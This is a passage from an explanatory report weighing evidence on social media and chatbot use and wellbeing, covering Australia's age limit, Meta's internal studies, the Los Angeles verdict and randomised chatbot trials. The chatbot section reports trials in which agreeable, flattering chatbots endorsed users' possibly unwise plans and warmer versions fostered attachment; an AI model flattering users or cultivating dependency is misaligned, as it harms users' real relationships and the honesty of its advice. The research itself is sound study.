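The unchanged wellbeing scores are almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful, because so few children stopped using it. Suppose stopping improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 SD. Use fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the average for all children would rise by 0.044 × 0.2, or about 0.009 SD. If a child's scores in the two surveys correlate at 0.7, a sample of 803 could reliably detect only a change ten times as large, about 0.09 SD or more, at the strict threshold eSafety used. Children who cut down without stopping would also raise the average, but probably not by nearly enough to detect. Luke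 Wolfenden, one of the Newcastle researchers, also expects effects on wellbeing to take time, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

### A single start date for the whole country

Better enforcement would make a change easier to detect, but it wouldn't show whether the law caused it. The law covered every Australian child under 16 from the same day, which left no exempt group of the same age to compare them with. The first survey took place at the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second during term. Children reported doing more homework in the second survey, and eSafety sensibly suggests that the school calendar may be the reason. The calendar could also affect mood, as could being four months older. A comparison group would have gone through the same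 changes, so subtracting its results would have removed their effects.

Researchers can look for substitute comparison groups, but each has a flaw. Australians aged 16 and 17 can keep their accounts, and in the Newcastle study daily use rose among those over 16 while it fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. But older teenagers may be changing in different ways regardless of the law, and they also lose something if their younger friends leave. New Zealand's teenagers aren't covered by the law, but their schools, economy and news differ from Australia's.

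eSafety plans to compare children who follow the restrictions with those who don't. That brings back the problem of choice, since a girl who gives up her account may have stricter parents or care less about social media. Even mistakes by age-checking software are not quite random. A 14-year-old who looks 17 is more likely to keep her account, and girls who mature early may differ in mood for other reasons.

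eSafety accepts that the evaluation will be better at showing whether the law contributed to a change than at proving that the law caused it. The government could have made the second task much easier by starting in some states a year before others, as Facebook had done with colleges for its own reasons. A chatbot company that changes its model for all users on one day creates the same difficulty.

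### What changing whole groups adds

The college study measured what happened when Facebook arrived, so it could detect lasting harm that a deactivation trial would miss. But nearly every American college had Facebook by the end of 2005, so Braghieri and colleagues could use their most reliable methods to compare colleges for only about two semesters after it arrived.

The estimate also includes students who never joined but whose friends did. These students alone are unlikely to explain the result. If only the roughly 15% without accounts had been harmed, they would have had to get worse by about 0.57 SD on average to produce the overall average of 0.085 SD.

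Bak-Coleman and colleagues warned that trials of individuals may miss much of the harm because of spillover. If so, Facebook's arrival at a whole college should have had a much larger effect than one person's departure. Braghieri and colleagues found effects of similar size on depression, 0.07 SD for arrival and 0.09 SD for leaving in the trial before the 2018 US midterm elections. This suggests that most of the effect came from a person's own use. But the comparison is between students in 2005 and adults in 2018, so differences in age or in the product could hide a larger group effect. The Bradford trial won't settle this either, because none of its pupils face the limit alone.

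Changes that apply to a whole group can also affect what children think is normal, unlike paying scattered volunteers to log off. In Australia, the share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, even though most of their classmates still used it. Publicity about the law may explain part of the fall, but a 12-year-old deciding whether to ask for an account is now a little less likely to think she needs one.

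## Expert reviews, Meta's internal studies and the 2026 verdict

Australia's government set its age limit before any trial like Bradford's had produced results. Scientific committees, health officials and a Los Angeles jury have also had to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and they have not all agreed.

### Three reviews with almost no sources in common

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent American reviews of social media and adolescent health from 2023 and 2024. (Przybylski co-wrote the 2019 survey analysis, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

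| Body | Length | Main conclusion | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association (APA), a professional association | Two reports, 6 and 11 pages | Social media is "not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people" | Safer design, industry standards and parental monitoring |
| National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise Congress | 287 pages | Research had not shown that "social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level" | Caution about strict age limits |
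| US Surgeon General's Office, part of the federal government | 25 pages | There was too little evidence to call social media "sufficiently safe" | Higher minimum ages and less access |

The conclusions of the National Academies and the Surgeon General could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If nobody has properly tested a new drug, nobody has shown that it is harmful or that it is safe. The National Academies wanted evidence of harm before supporting restrictions, while the Surgeon General wanted evidence of safety before accepting the status quo. The National Academies also considered the health of a whole population, whereas the Surgeon General considered the safety of a product.

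Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski first checked whether the reviewers had read the same research. They extracted all 1,063 citations, which included 617 different journal articles. Only four of these articles (0.6%) appeared in all three reviews, and another 20 appeared in two.

Differences in how many articles the reviews cited explain part of that tiny overlap. The National Academies cited 527 journal articles and the Surgeon General only 64, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 12%. But the reviewers also relied on different studies, as at least 40 of the Surgeon General's 64 articles appeared in neither of the other reviews.

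To compare the kinds of study in the reviews, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski had an AI system classify the 355 articles about social media's effects by method, platform, health outcome and sample, using their abstracts. About 17% used a method that could support a causal conclusion, and 82% didn't specify a platform. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers found no significant differences between the reviews in these respects. They concluded that the reviewers differed mainly in how they interpreted and presented similar evidence.

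That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't fully establish it. In the Surgeon General's review, 31% of articles could support a causal conclusion, compared with 15% in the National Academies' review. With only 49 relevant articles in the Surgeon General's review, a test could easily miss a real difference. Two reviews could also cite the same mix of methods, platforms, outcomes and samples but choose studies with opposite results.

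Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski then examined how the reviewers used individual studies. They didn't audit every citation, but some of the examples they found are embarrassing for the reviewers. The APA supported a claim about the risks of infinite scrolling with a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. Members of the APA's advisory panel had written a fifth of the academic work it cited, compared with 3% for the National Academies' committee.

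The Surgeon General cited one study as evidence that online content about self-harm can make it seem normal. He left out the study's finding that users often supported one another and suggested treatment.

The National Academies did best on these measures because they more often described a study's limitations and included results that complicated their case. For example, all the reviewers had access to research by Orben, Przybylski and colleagues on the ages at which young people are more sensitive to social media. The National Academies gave those ages as 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, whereas the APA wrote only that risks were probably greater in early adolescence.

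However, a committee can describe a study accurately and still choose the wrong number for a question about depression in girls. Haidt and Rausch object that the National Academies gave prominence to Hancock's meta-analysis, which found a near-zero average across a mixture of outcomes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later cited the National Academies' review in his company's defence before the US Senate.

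In the executive summary of the World Happiness Report (2026), which includes chapters from both camps, the economist John Helliwell and his fellow editors conclude that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and that heavy use is an important reason young people's wellbeing has fallen there. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. They also report that Latin America combines heavy social media use with high youth wellbeing, and that the stronger links between use and wellbeing in the worst-affected countries don't account for the large declines.

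### Comparing the costs of two errors

Haidt and Rausch explain that civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities because neither kind of mistake is consistently worse than the other. They want readers to use the same standard for social media, but they also argue that wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic, while a false alarm would do little harm. If they are right about how these mistakes compare, their reasoning supports acting on a probability well below 50%.

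A simple formula gives the probability at which a rule becomes worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that social media causes serious harm, *C* the cost of the rule if it doesn't, and *H* the net harm that the rule would prevent if it does. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected loss from not acting is *p* × *H*. The rule is worthwhile if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Two ministers might read the same studies and agree that the probability of serious harm is 40%, yet vote differently on an age limit. One thinks missing a real harm would be four times as bad as imposing a needless limit, so she would support a limit at any probability above 20% and votes for it. The other thinks a needless limit would be twice as bad as missing a real harm, so he would need a probability above 67% and votes against it. Another study might change their estimates, but it wouldn't resolve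 their disagreement about which mistake is worse.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski think rules based on weak evidence can themselves do harm. They cite warnings that strict age limits may disadvantage young people who benefit from online contact, while leaving the real causes of harm in place. They also worry that people will trust scientists less if officials overstate the evidence.

This calculation should also include the benefits that Haidt and Rausch set aside. In a Pew survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported through tough times. Haidt and Rausch reply that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too, but the comparison doesn't reduce what these teenagers would lose under an age limit.

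Haidt and Rausch's best argument that restrictions would do little harm is that children have other ways to keep in touch and that many young people want restrictions. In a British survey of people aged 16 to 24, 55% said life would be better if social media were banned for under-16s, and 22% said it would be worse. But none of the respondents would have lost an account, so the survey is weak evidence about how much a ban would harm the children who would lose theirs.

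The other side of the calculation depends on whether the rule works. Suppose the harm from social media, if real, is ten times as bad as a needless age limit. A rule that prevented all of it would be worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real were above 9%. If the rule prevented only a tenth of the harm and had the same downsides, the threshold would rise to 50%. Australia's early results make that a realistic concern, although a rule that many children ignore probably has smaller downsides too.

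Less restrictive measures need less evidence. Turning off autoplay for 13-year-olds would restrict them far less than closing their accounts, so someone who opposes an age limit could consistently support that change on the same evidence.

### Project Mercury

Companies have evidence that reviewers usually can't see. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. People who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes these results, which lawyers for American school districts quoted from internal documents in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms.

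According to the lawyers, Meta called off further work and blamed the findings on media coverage of the company. One staff researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

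Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the lawyers of cherry-picking quotes. In a social media post that Fast Company quoted, he wrote that people who believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it. He added that public deactivation studies had found the same, and that none of this showed the platform's actual effect.

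Expectations are a problem in such trials, but Stone's explanation doesn't rule out harm. Someone whom Facebook makes miserable is more likely to believe it is bad for her, so the people who would gain most from leaving might also be the ones who expect to gain.

His comparison with public research is a good reason to count Project Mercury alongside published trials rather than treat it as uniquely damning or discard it. Allcott's team had already published a trial in which people felt better after four weeks off Facebook. To count Mercury with those trials, researchers would need the number of participants and the size of the effect, but Insurance Journal reports only the direction.

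The school districts' case has continued. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge refused to decide one district's claims in the companies' favour without a trial. The judge found the claims strong enough to go forward but did not rule on whether they were true.

### Meta's surveys of users and clinicians

Meta's internal surveys cover many more people than a typical academic study, but they are better evidence for some harms than for others. The Instagram survey that asked about unwanted sexual advances covered more than 200,000 people of all ages. Among those aged 13 to 15, 28% had witnessed bullying on the platform within a week. A 14-year-old knows whether a stranger has sent her a sexual message, so a survey is a reasonable way to measure how often that happens.

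A teenage girl can't easily know how she would feel if Instagram didn't exist. In a Meta study across six countries, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. Another survey, of 50,590 users in ten countries, found that 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. These answers are good reasons to investigate, but they don't measure the change in depression that Instagram causes.

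Meta also studied the views of more than 1,000 psychiatrists, psychologists, therapists and social workers. Of these clinicians, 81% said social media worsens their patients' anxiety disorders, and 78% said it worsens depressive disorders. Clinicians know their patients well, but they rarely meet teenagers who use Instagram without trouble, so their experience is a poor guide to the average user.

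Haidt and Rausch go further and treat employees' messages as proof that Meta knows it is harming millions of children. In one chat, a researcher called Instagram a drug and compared her colleagues to pushers. The chat is strong evidence of what she believed, and it matters in a lawsuit about what the company knew. But it adds little to an estimate of how many teenagers became depressed, unless she had data that outside researchers lack.

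### How companies can influence research

A company can mislead readers by publishing only some of its results, even if each one is accurate. Suppose it runs five trials and finds that leaving its platform improves mood by 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 SD, an average of 0.05 SD. If it publishes only the three smallest results, readers will see an average of 0.027 SD, about half as much.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes this and several subtler methods. A company can fund honest academics whose approach already suits it, pay for research into other causes of a problem, or choose designs and statistical standards that make harm harder to detect.

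One of their examples comes from the 2020 election study. Leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.015. After correction for testing many outcomes, the value was 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05. Meta's researchers had used a looser limit of 0.1 in earlier work on benefits to well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but this double standard makes benefits easier to establish than harms.

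The same study also shows that a company can be involved in research without hiding unfavorable results. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had no authority to restrict the findings, and the academics published a result showing that people felt slightly better without Facebook. Such agreements protect the studies that a company agrees to, but outsiders still can't see which ones it turned down.

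Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in writing that the company's lawyers often said a study couldn't go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. He said they also edited the results of nearly all his reports after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021. If his account is right, the leak gave Meta a reason to collect less evidence in future, even though it gave the public more evidence about past harms.

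The documents that do become public are a selection too. Haidt and Rausch's catalogue of Meta's internal research contains 31 studies, all from whistleblowers or lawsuits, according to After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*. Meta has little reason to publish studies that found harm, and the whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers who release them have little reason to include studies that found none. Readers therefore see two collections with opposite biases and can't work out the truth by averaging them.

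### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or by her initials, KGM. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child.

Her lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, but not that it was the only or main cause. US law protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds, and the jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

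Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and said Kaley had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and ten consistently sided with Kaley. The jury found that the companies knew or should have known that their platforms were dangerous for children, and that they failed to warn of the danger. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a separate case that also concerned child sexual exploitation (Good Morning America, 2026).

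In June the Los Angeles trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

A second Los Angeles trial, with two other plaintiffs, was due in November. Meta settled with both in October, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled during jury selection. As a result, there was no second verdict. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid bad publicity or legal costs, so the settlements are weak evidence about what social media does to teenagers.

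### One plaintiff and the average user

Even if the jury was right about Kaley, its verdict can't show how many other people social media has harmed. Her case would look the same whether the platforms had seriously harmed one child in three or one in ten thousand. People whose lives social media has improved don't sue, and Kaley isn't a typical user, since she began very young and used it all day.

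Group statistics can't settle an individual case either. An average effect near zero wouldn't show that the jury was wrong, since a few teenagers could still have suffered badly. And if heavy users were twice as likely as other teenagers to be depressed, and social media caused all of the excess, half of the depressed heavy users would be depressed because of it, but the figures wouldn't show which half. The jurors needed evidence about Kaley's own history to decide her case.

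The jury also had to make a different comparison from the one in most research. Surveys and deactivation trials compare more use with less, so their results include the effects of the content people see. The jurors had to consider whether Kaley would have suffered less if the companies had designed the same services more carefully and warned her of the dangers. A trial that tested this would leave people on Instagram and switch off features such as autoplay and notifications for a random subset.

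Lawyers can be selective with research too. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski cite an analysis in which Richards and colleagues found that plaintiffs suing social media companies in American courts had relied in their filings on some outdated studies, narrow samples and vaguely defined health outcomes. Opposing lawyers can expose such weaknesses at trial, but they don't get the chance if the case settles first.

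## The first randomised trials of chatbot use

Allcott's team ran their first trial of leaving Facebook when the site was 14 years old, whereas researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial of using ChatGPT less than two and a half years after its release. Later trials have compared using a chatbot with playing word games, writing in a journal, talking to a stranger, using a colder chatbot and going two weeks without AI.

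### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of talking with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to a warmer, more expressive one. Some talked about whatever they liked, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal (what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (how historical events shaped modern technology).

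The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it), and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of life).

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the differences between conditions were small. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up less dependent on it and slightly less lonely than those who typed. People with personal prompts ended up less dependent but slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

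Controlling for time is a problem here because the assigned condition affected how long people talked. Those with the warm voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. Time is therefore a possible mediator, like sleep in the surveys of teenagers, and even in this trial the results that control for it are not a plain comparison of randomly assigned groups.

Across all nine conditions, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

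### Heavier users inside the trial

The most quoted finding is that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and used it more compulsively, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. But the researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. They let participants choose how long to use ChatGPT, and average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The finding is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. A breakup in the second week, for example, might lead someone to talk to ChatGPT for longer and also leave them lonelier in the fourth.

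*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a commentary in Frontiers in Medicine, disputes the interpretation that chatbot use caused harm, arguing that lonelier people probably chose to use the chatbot more. It gives the example of an imaginary participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most people at the end, so if he was also a heavy user, the commentary claims, the analysis would link his heavy use to loneliness even though he had improved.

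That example doesn't work, because Fang's team adjusted for loneliness at the start. By their figures, someone who started at 32 would be expected to finish at about 30. A heavy user who started there and finished at 22 would count as evidence that heavy use goes with improvement.

The broader objection still holds because, as in the tracking studies of teenagers, adjusting for starting scores removes only part of the earlier difference between people and doesn't account for anything that happened during the month. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week of chatting, so the analysis also treats any effect of that week as a difference people started with.

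The commentary also fairly criticises the choice of comparison groups. People in the open-ended condition could talk about their personal problems, so the impersonal condition would have been a cleaner contrast with personal conversation. Its recommendation to treat the average fall in loneliness as the study's main result is less convincing. That fall has no comparison group, so it is no better evidence of benefit than the correlation is of harm. The commentary accepts that the same limitations prevent anyone from concluding that chatbots are safe.

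A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot for different lengths of time, for example five or thirty minutes a day.

### A companion chatbot or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and those who finished the study did their assigned activity 6.6 days a week on average.

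The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with other people. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

This result is much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because only 78 Replika users and 77 game players finished. A standard approximation gives the number of people a simple two-group trial needs:

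people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. That requires *d* to be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. With *n* people in each group, the squared standard error is 2/*n*, so *n* must be about 2 × 2.8² / *d*², or roughly 16 / *d*².

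With 78 people per group, *d* comes to 0.45. That is about twice the benefits that Burnell's team found in trials of cutting down on social media, and more than seven times the 0.06 SD from the 2020 Facebook trial. If three weeks of Replika made people lonelier by 0.2 SD, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would require 400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.06 SD would require more than 4,400.

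Researchers can detect smaller differences with the same number of people by adjusting for starting scores. If loneliness scores at the start and end correlate at 0.8, the adjustment lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.45 to about 0.27. Guingrich and Graziano instead compared the two groups separately at each survey.

Pooling a few small trials may not help much. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three loneliness trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. That range includes effects larger than almost any psychological treatment achieves.

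Small trials can also overestimate effects. With 78 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.31 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, any significant result in the right direction would be at least three times the true effect.

Guingrich and Graziano draw more attention to a pattern within the Replika group, where people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People who attributed more of a mind to the word games also tended to report greater social effects from those games (0.33), so part of the pattern may come from people who give high ratings to whatever they are asked about. Seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on the separate social health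 questionnaire.

### A stranger, a journal or nothing

The result of even a very large trial depends on its control group. In an invented example, after two weeks, lonely students average 52 on a loneliness scale if they do nothing, 50 if they keep a journal, 50 if they talk to a chatbot and 47 if they text another student. The chatbot reduces loneliness compared with doing nothing, makes no difference compared with keeping a journal, and leaves students lonelier than texting another student does.

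For a student who would otherwise get no support, the right comparison is between using a chatbot and getting nothing. Comparing a chatbot with a journal or a game shows whether the conversation has any effect beyond that of a daily routine. Comparing it with a person matters most if people are likely to talk to the chatbot instead of each other.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia made two of these comparisons in one trial (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no more effective at reducing loneliness than keeping the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after a chat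 than after writing.

The amount of contact probably doesn't explain the result, since students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with both Sam and their human partners, according to Gizmodo. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students benefited from being able to support someone in return. That is plausible, but the trial didn't vary how much support students could give, so it can't show whether this or some other advantage of a human partner made the difference.

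One advantage of the human partners is that a fellow student can become a friend on campus. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies AI companions, notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that the human partners had also met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot, Sam, remembered earlier conversations. The trial had about 99 students in each group, so it could also have missed a modest advantage of the chatbot over the journal.

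Li's team caution that they have not shown chatbots to be harmful. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks a companion chatbot might still help people with fewer opportunities to meet others, such as isolated elderly adults.

An earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues seems to contradict the Canadian one. They found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. The timing of the measurements may explain much of the disagreement. Li told 404 Media that people do report feeling better when researchers ask them right after a chat. A student could feel less lonely after a chat every evening and still be as lonely at the end of two weeks as at the start.

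De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students given nothing. That comparison can help a university decide whether to pay for the app. But because the control group had nothing to use, the trial can't separate the effect of the app from the effect of expecting it to help.

### Warm and flattering chatbots

Other researchers have given nearly all participants a chatbot and varied how it behaves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal calculations of Meta's Llama 3.1 to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and a topic, either personal and emotional matters or British politics, and asked them to talk to the chatbot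 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People given the warmer versions became more attached than those given the colder ones. They were 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when the week's conversations ended, and rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. As the novelty wore off, people rated the warmer versions only 4 points more engaging than the colder ones, down from 11. For 23% of all participants, attachment grew while liking declined. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it is based on people's ratings and is not a diagnosis. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one.

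The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. Unlike the Replika result, this estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as small as the Facebook trial's. But it compares one chatbot with another, so it could be zero even if the warm and cold versions both made people slightly more depressed.

The topic mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed their emotions had worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. This fits with the slightly greater loneliness among people given personal prompts in the MIT trial, though both differences are tiny. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed their emotions were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. That suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm. But the researchers recruited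 the one-conversation group separately, so this comparison was not randomised.

A flattering chatbot may do more to make people less satisfied with each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three chatbots or to none. One chatbot agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one raised objections. In 12 conversations over three weeks, participants discussed plans that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship.

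Participants given the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent just as much time with other people, but came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. The researchers' analysis suggests that they became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did.

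The satisfaction result was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The neutral chatbot was unusual because the researchers ran its replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of added agreement, but the 0.20 SD difference doesn't show how using either chatbot compares with using none. Because the trial compares chatbot designs, it is closer to the design question in the Los Angeles case. Making the product less agreeable might put users off. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles, 55% chose the agreeable one.

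### Two weeks without AI assistants

In the newest of these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

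The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. Their emotional state and general well-being did not improve significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through work problems with colleagues. If chatbot use reduces this kind of contact, a survey only about companionship won't detect the reduction.

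The evidence for the effect on loneliness is encouraging but not strong (*p* = 0.028). Before the trial, the researchers had predicted effects on both loneliness and emotional state. The simplest correction for testing two outcomes would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, and the result would narrowly miss it. The researchers also changed their main statistical method after registering the trial, though the original kind of analysis gave similar estimates.

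Dropout may also have biased the results. About 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the more sociable members of the one-day group were more likely to leave, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout and again got similar results, but they could adjust only for traits they had measured. The trial also shares the limits of the social media deactivation trials, including participants' expectations and the exclusion of anyone who wanted more money to quit.

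The table lists the comparisons and the smallest difference each had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the same formula and without adjusting for starting scores. Adjustment and repeated surveys made several of the larger trials more precise than these figures.

| Comparison | Question it answers | People per group | Smallest detectable difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games, Guingrich and Graziano | Does a companion do more than another daily pastime? | 78 | 0.45 |
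| Chatbot, stranger or journal, UBC | Is it as good as a person, or better than a routine? | 99 | 0.40 |
| Two weeks or one day without AI, Zhao and colleagues | What happens when existing users stop for a while? | 312 | 0.23 |
| Voice or text, Fang and colleagues | Which way of talking to ChatGPT is better? | 327 | 0.22 |
| Agreeable or neutral, Ibrahim and colleagues | Does added agreement do harm? | 341 | 0.22 |
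| Warmer or colder, Kirk and colleagues | Does a friendlier manner help or harm? | 800 | 0.14 |

None of these researchers took a companion chatbot away from people who already relied on it. The Replika trial measured the effect of starting to use one at a researcher's request, and Zhao's trial measured the effect of stopping chatbot use that was mostly practical. If the harm or benefit of a companion depends on a bond that takes months to form, neither trial would have detected it.

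### Adult volunteers and older models

Nearly everyone in these trials was an adult. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed randomised trials that included adolescents and young adults, but those trials tested chatbots as a way to reduce distress or encourage healthy habits, not what happens when a 14-year-old adopts one as a friend. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, found that randomised trials were more common for therapeutic chatbots than for companions.

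Chatbots' effects on the average adult may not predict their effects on the teenagers most likely to get involved with them. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

The trials were also short, lasting one to six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, but without random assignment.

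Several of the results come from models that companies have since replaced. Fang's participants used GPT-4o, and Kirk's used a Llama model in spring 2025 that was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Even Ibrahim's team, who ran their experiments in early 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, with no memory of earlier conversations. Today's chatbots may be better or worse for loneliness than these. Kirk's team tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that scores for friendly, relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

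Comparisons of how chatbots behave should stay relevant longer than estimates of one product's effects. If a chatbot's agreement makes people less satisfied with their friends, that finding will matter for as long as chatbots flatter their users, whereas a small advantage of GPT-4o's voice over its text may already be out of date.

Researchers planning a new trial have to choose between these problems. Ibrahim's team kept one model throughout, so every participant in a group got the same treatment, but few people still use that model. Zhao's participants gave up the AI products they were using in 2026. That result is more relevant to current users, but it can't show which feature of those products, if any, had kept participants from seeing other people.

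## Companion users followed over time and through sudden product changes

Besides running trials, researchers have studied longer relationships with companion chatbots by surveying the same users repeatedly and by analysing what users wrote online when a company changed or withdrew their companion.

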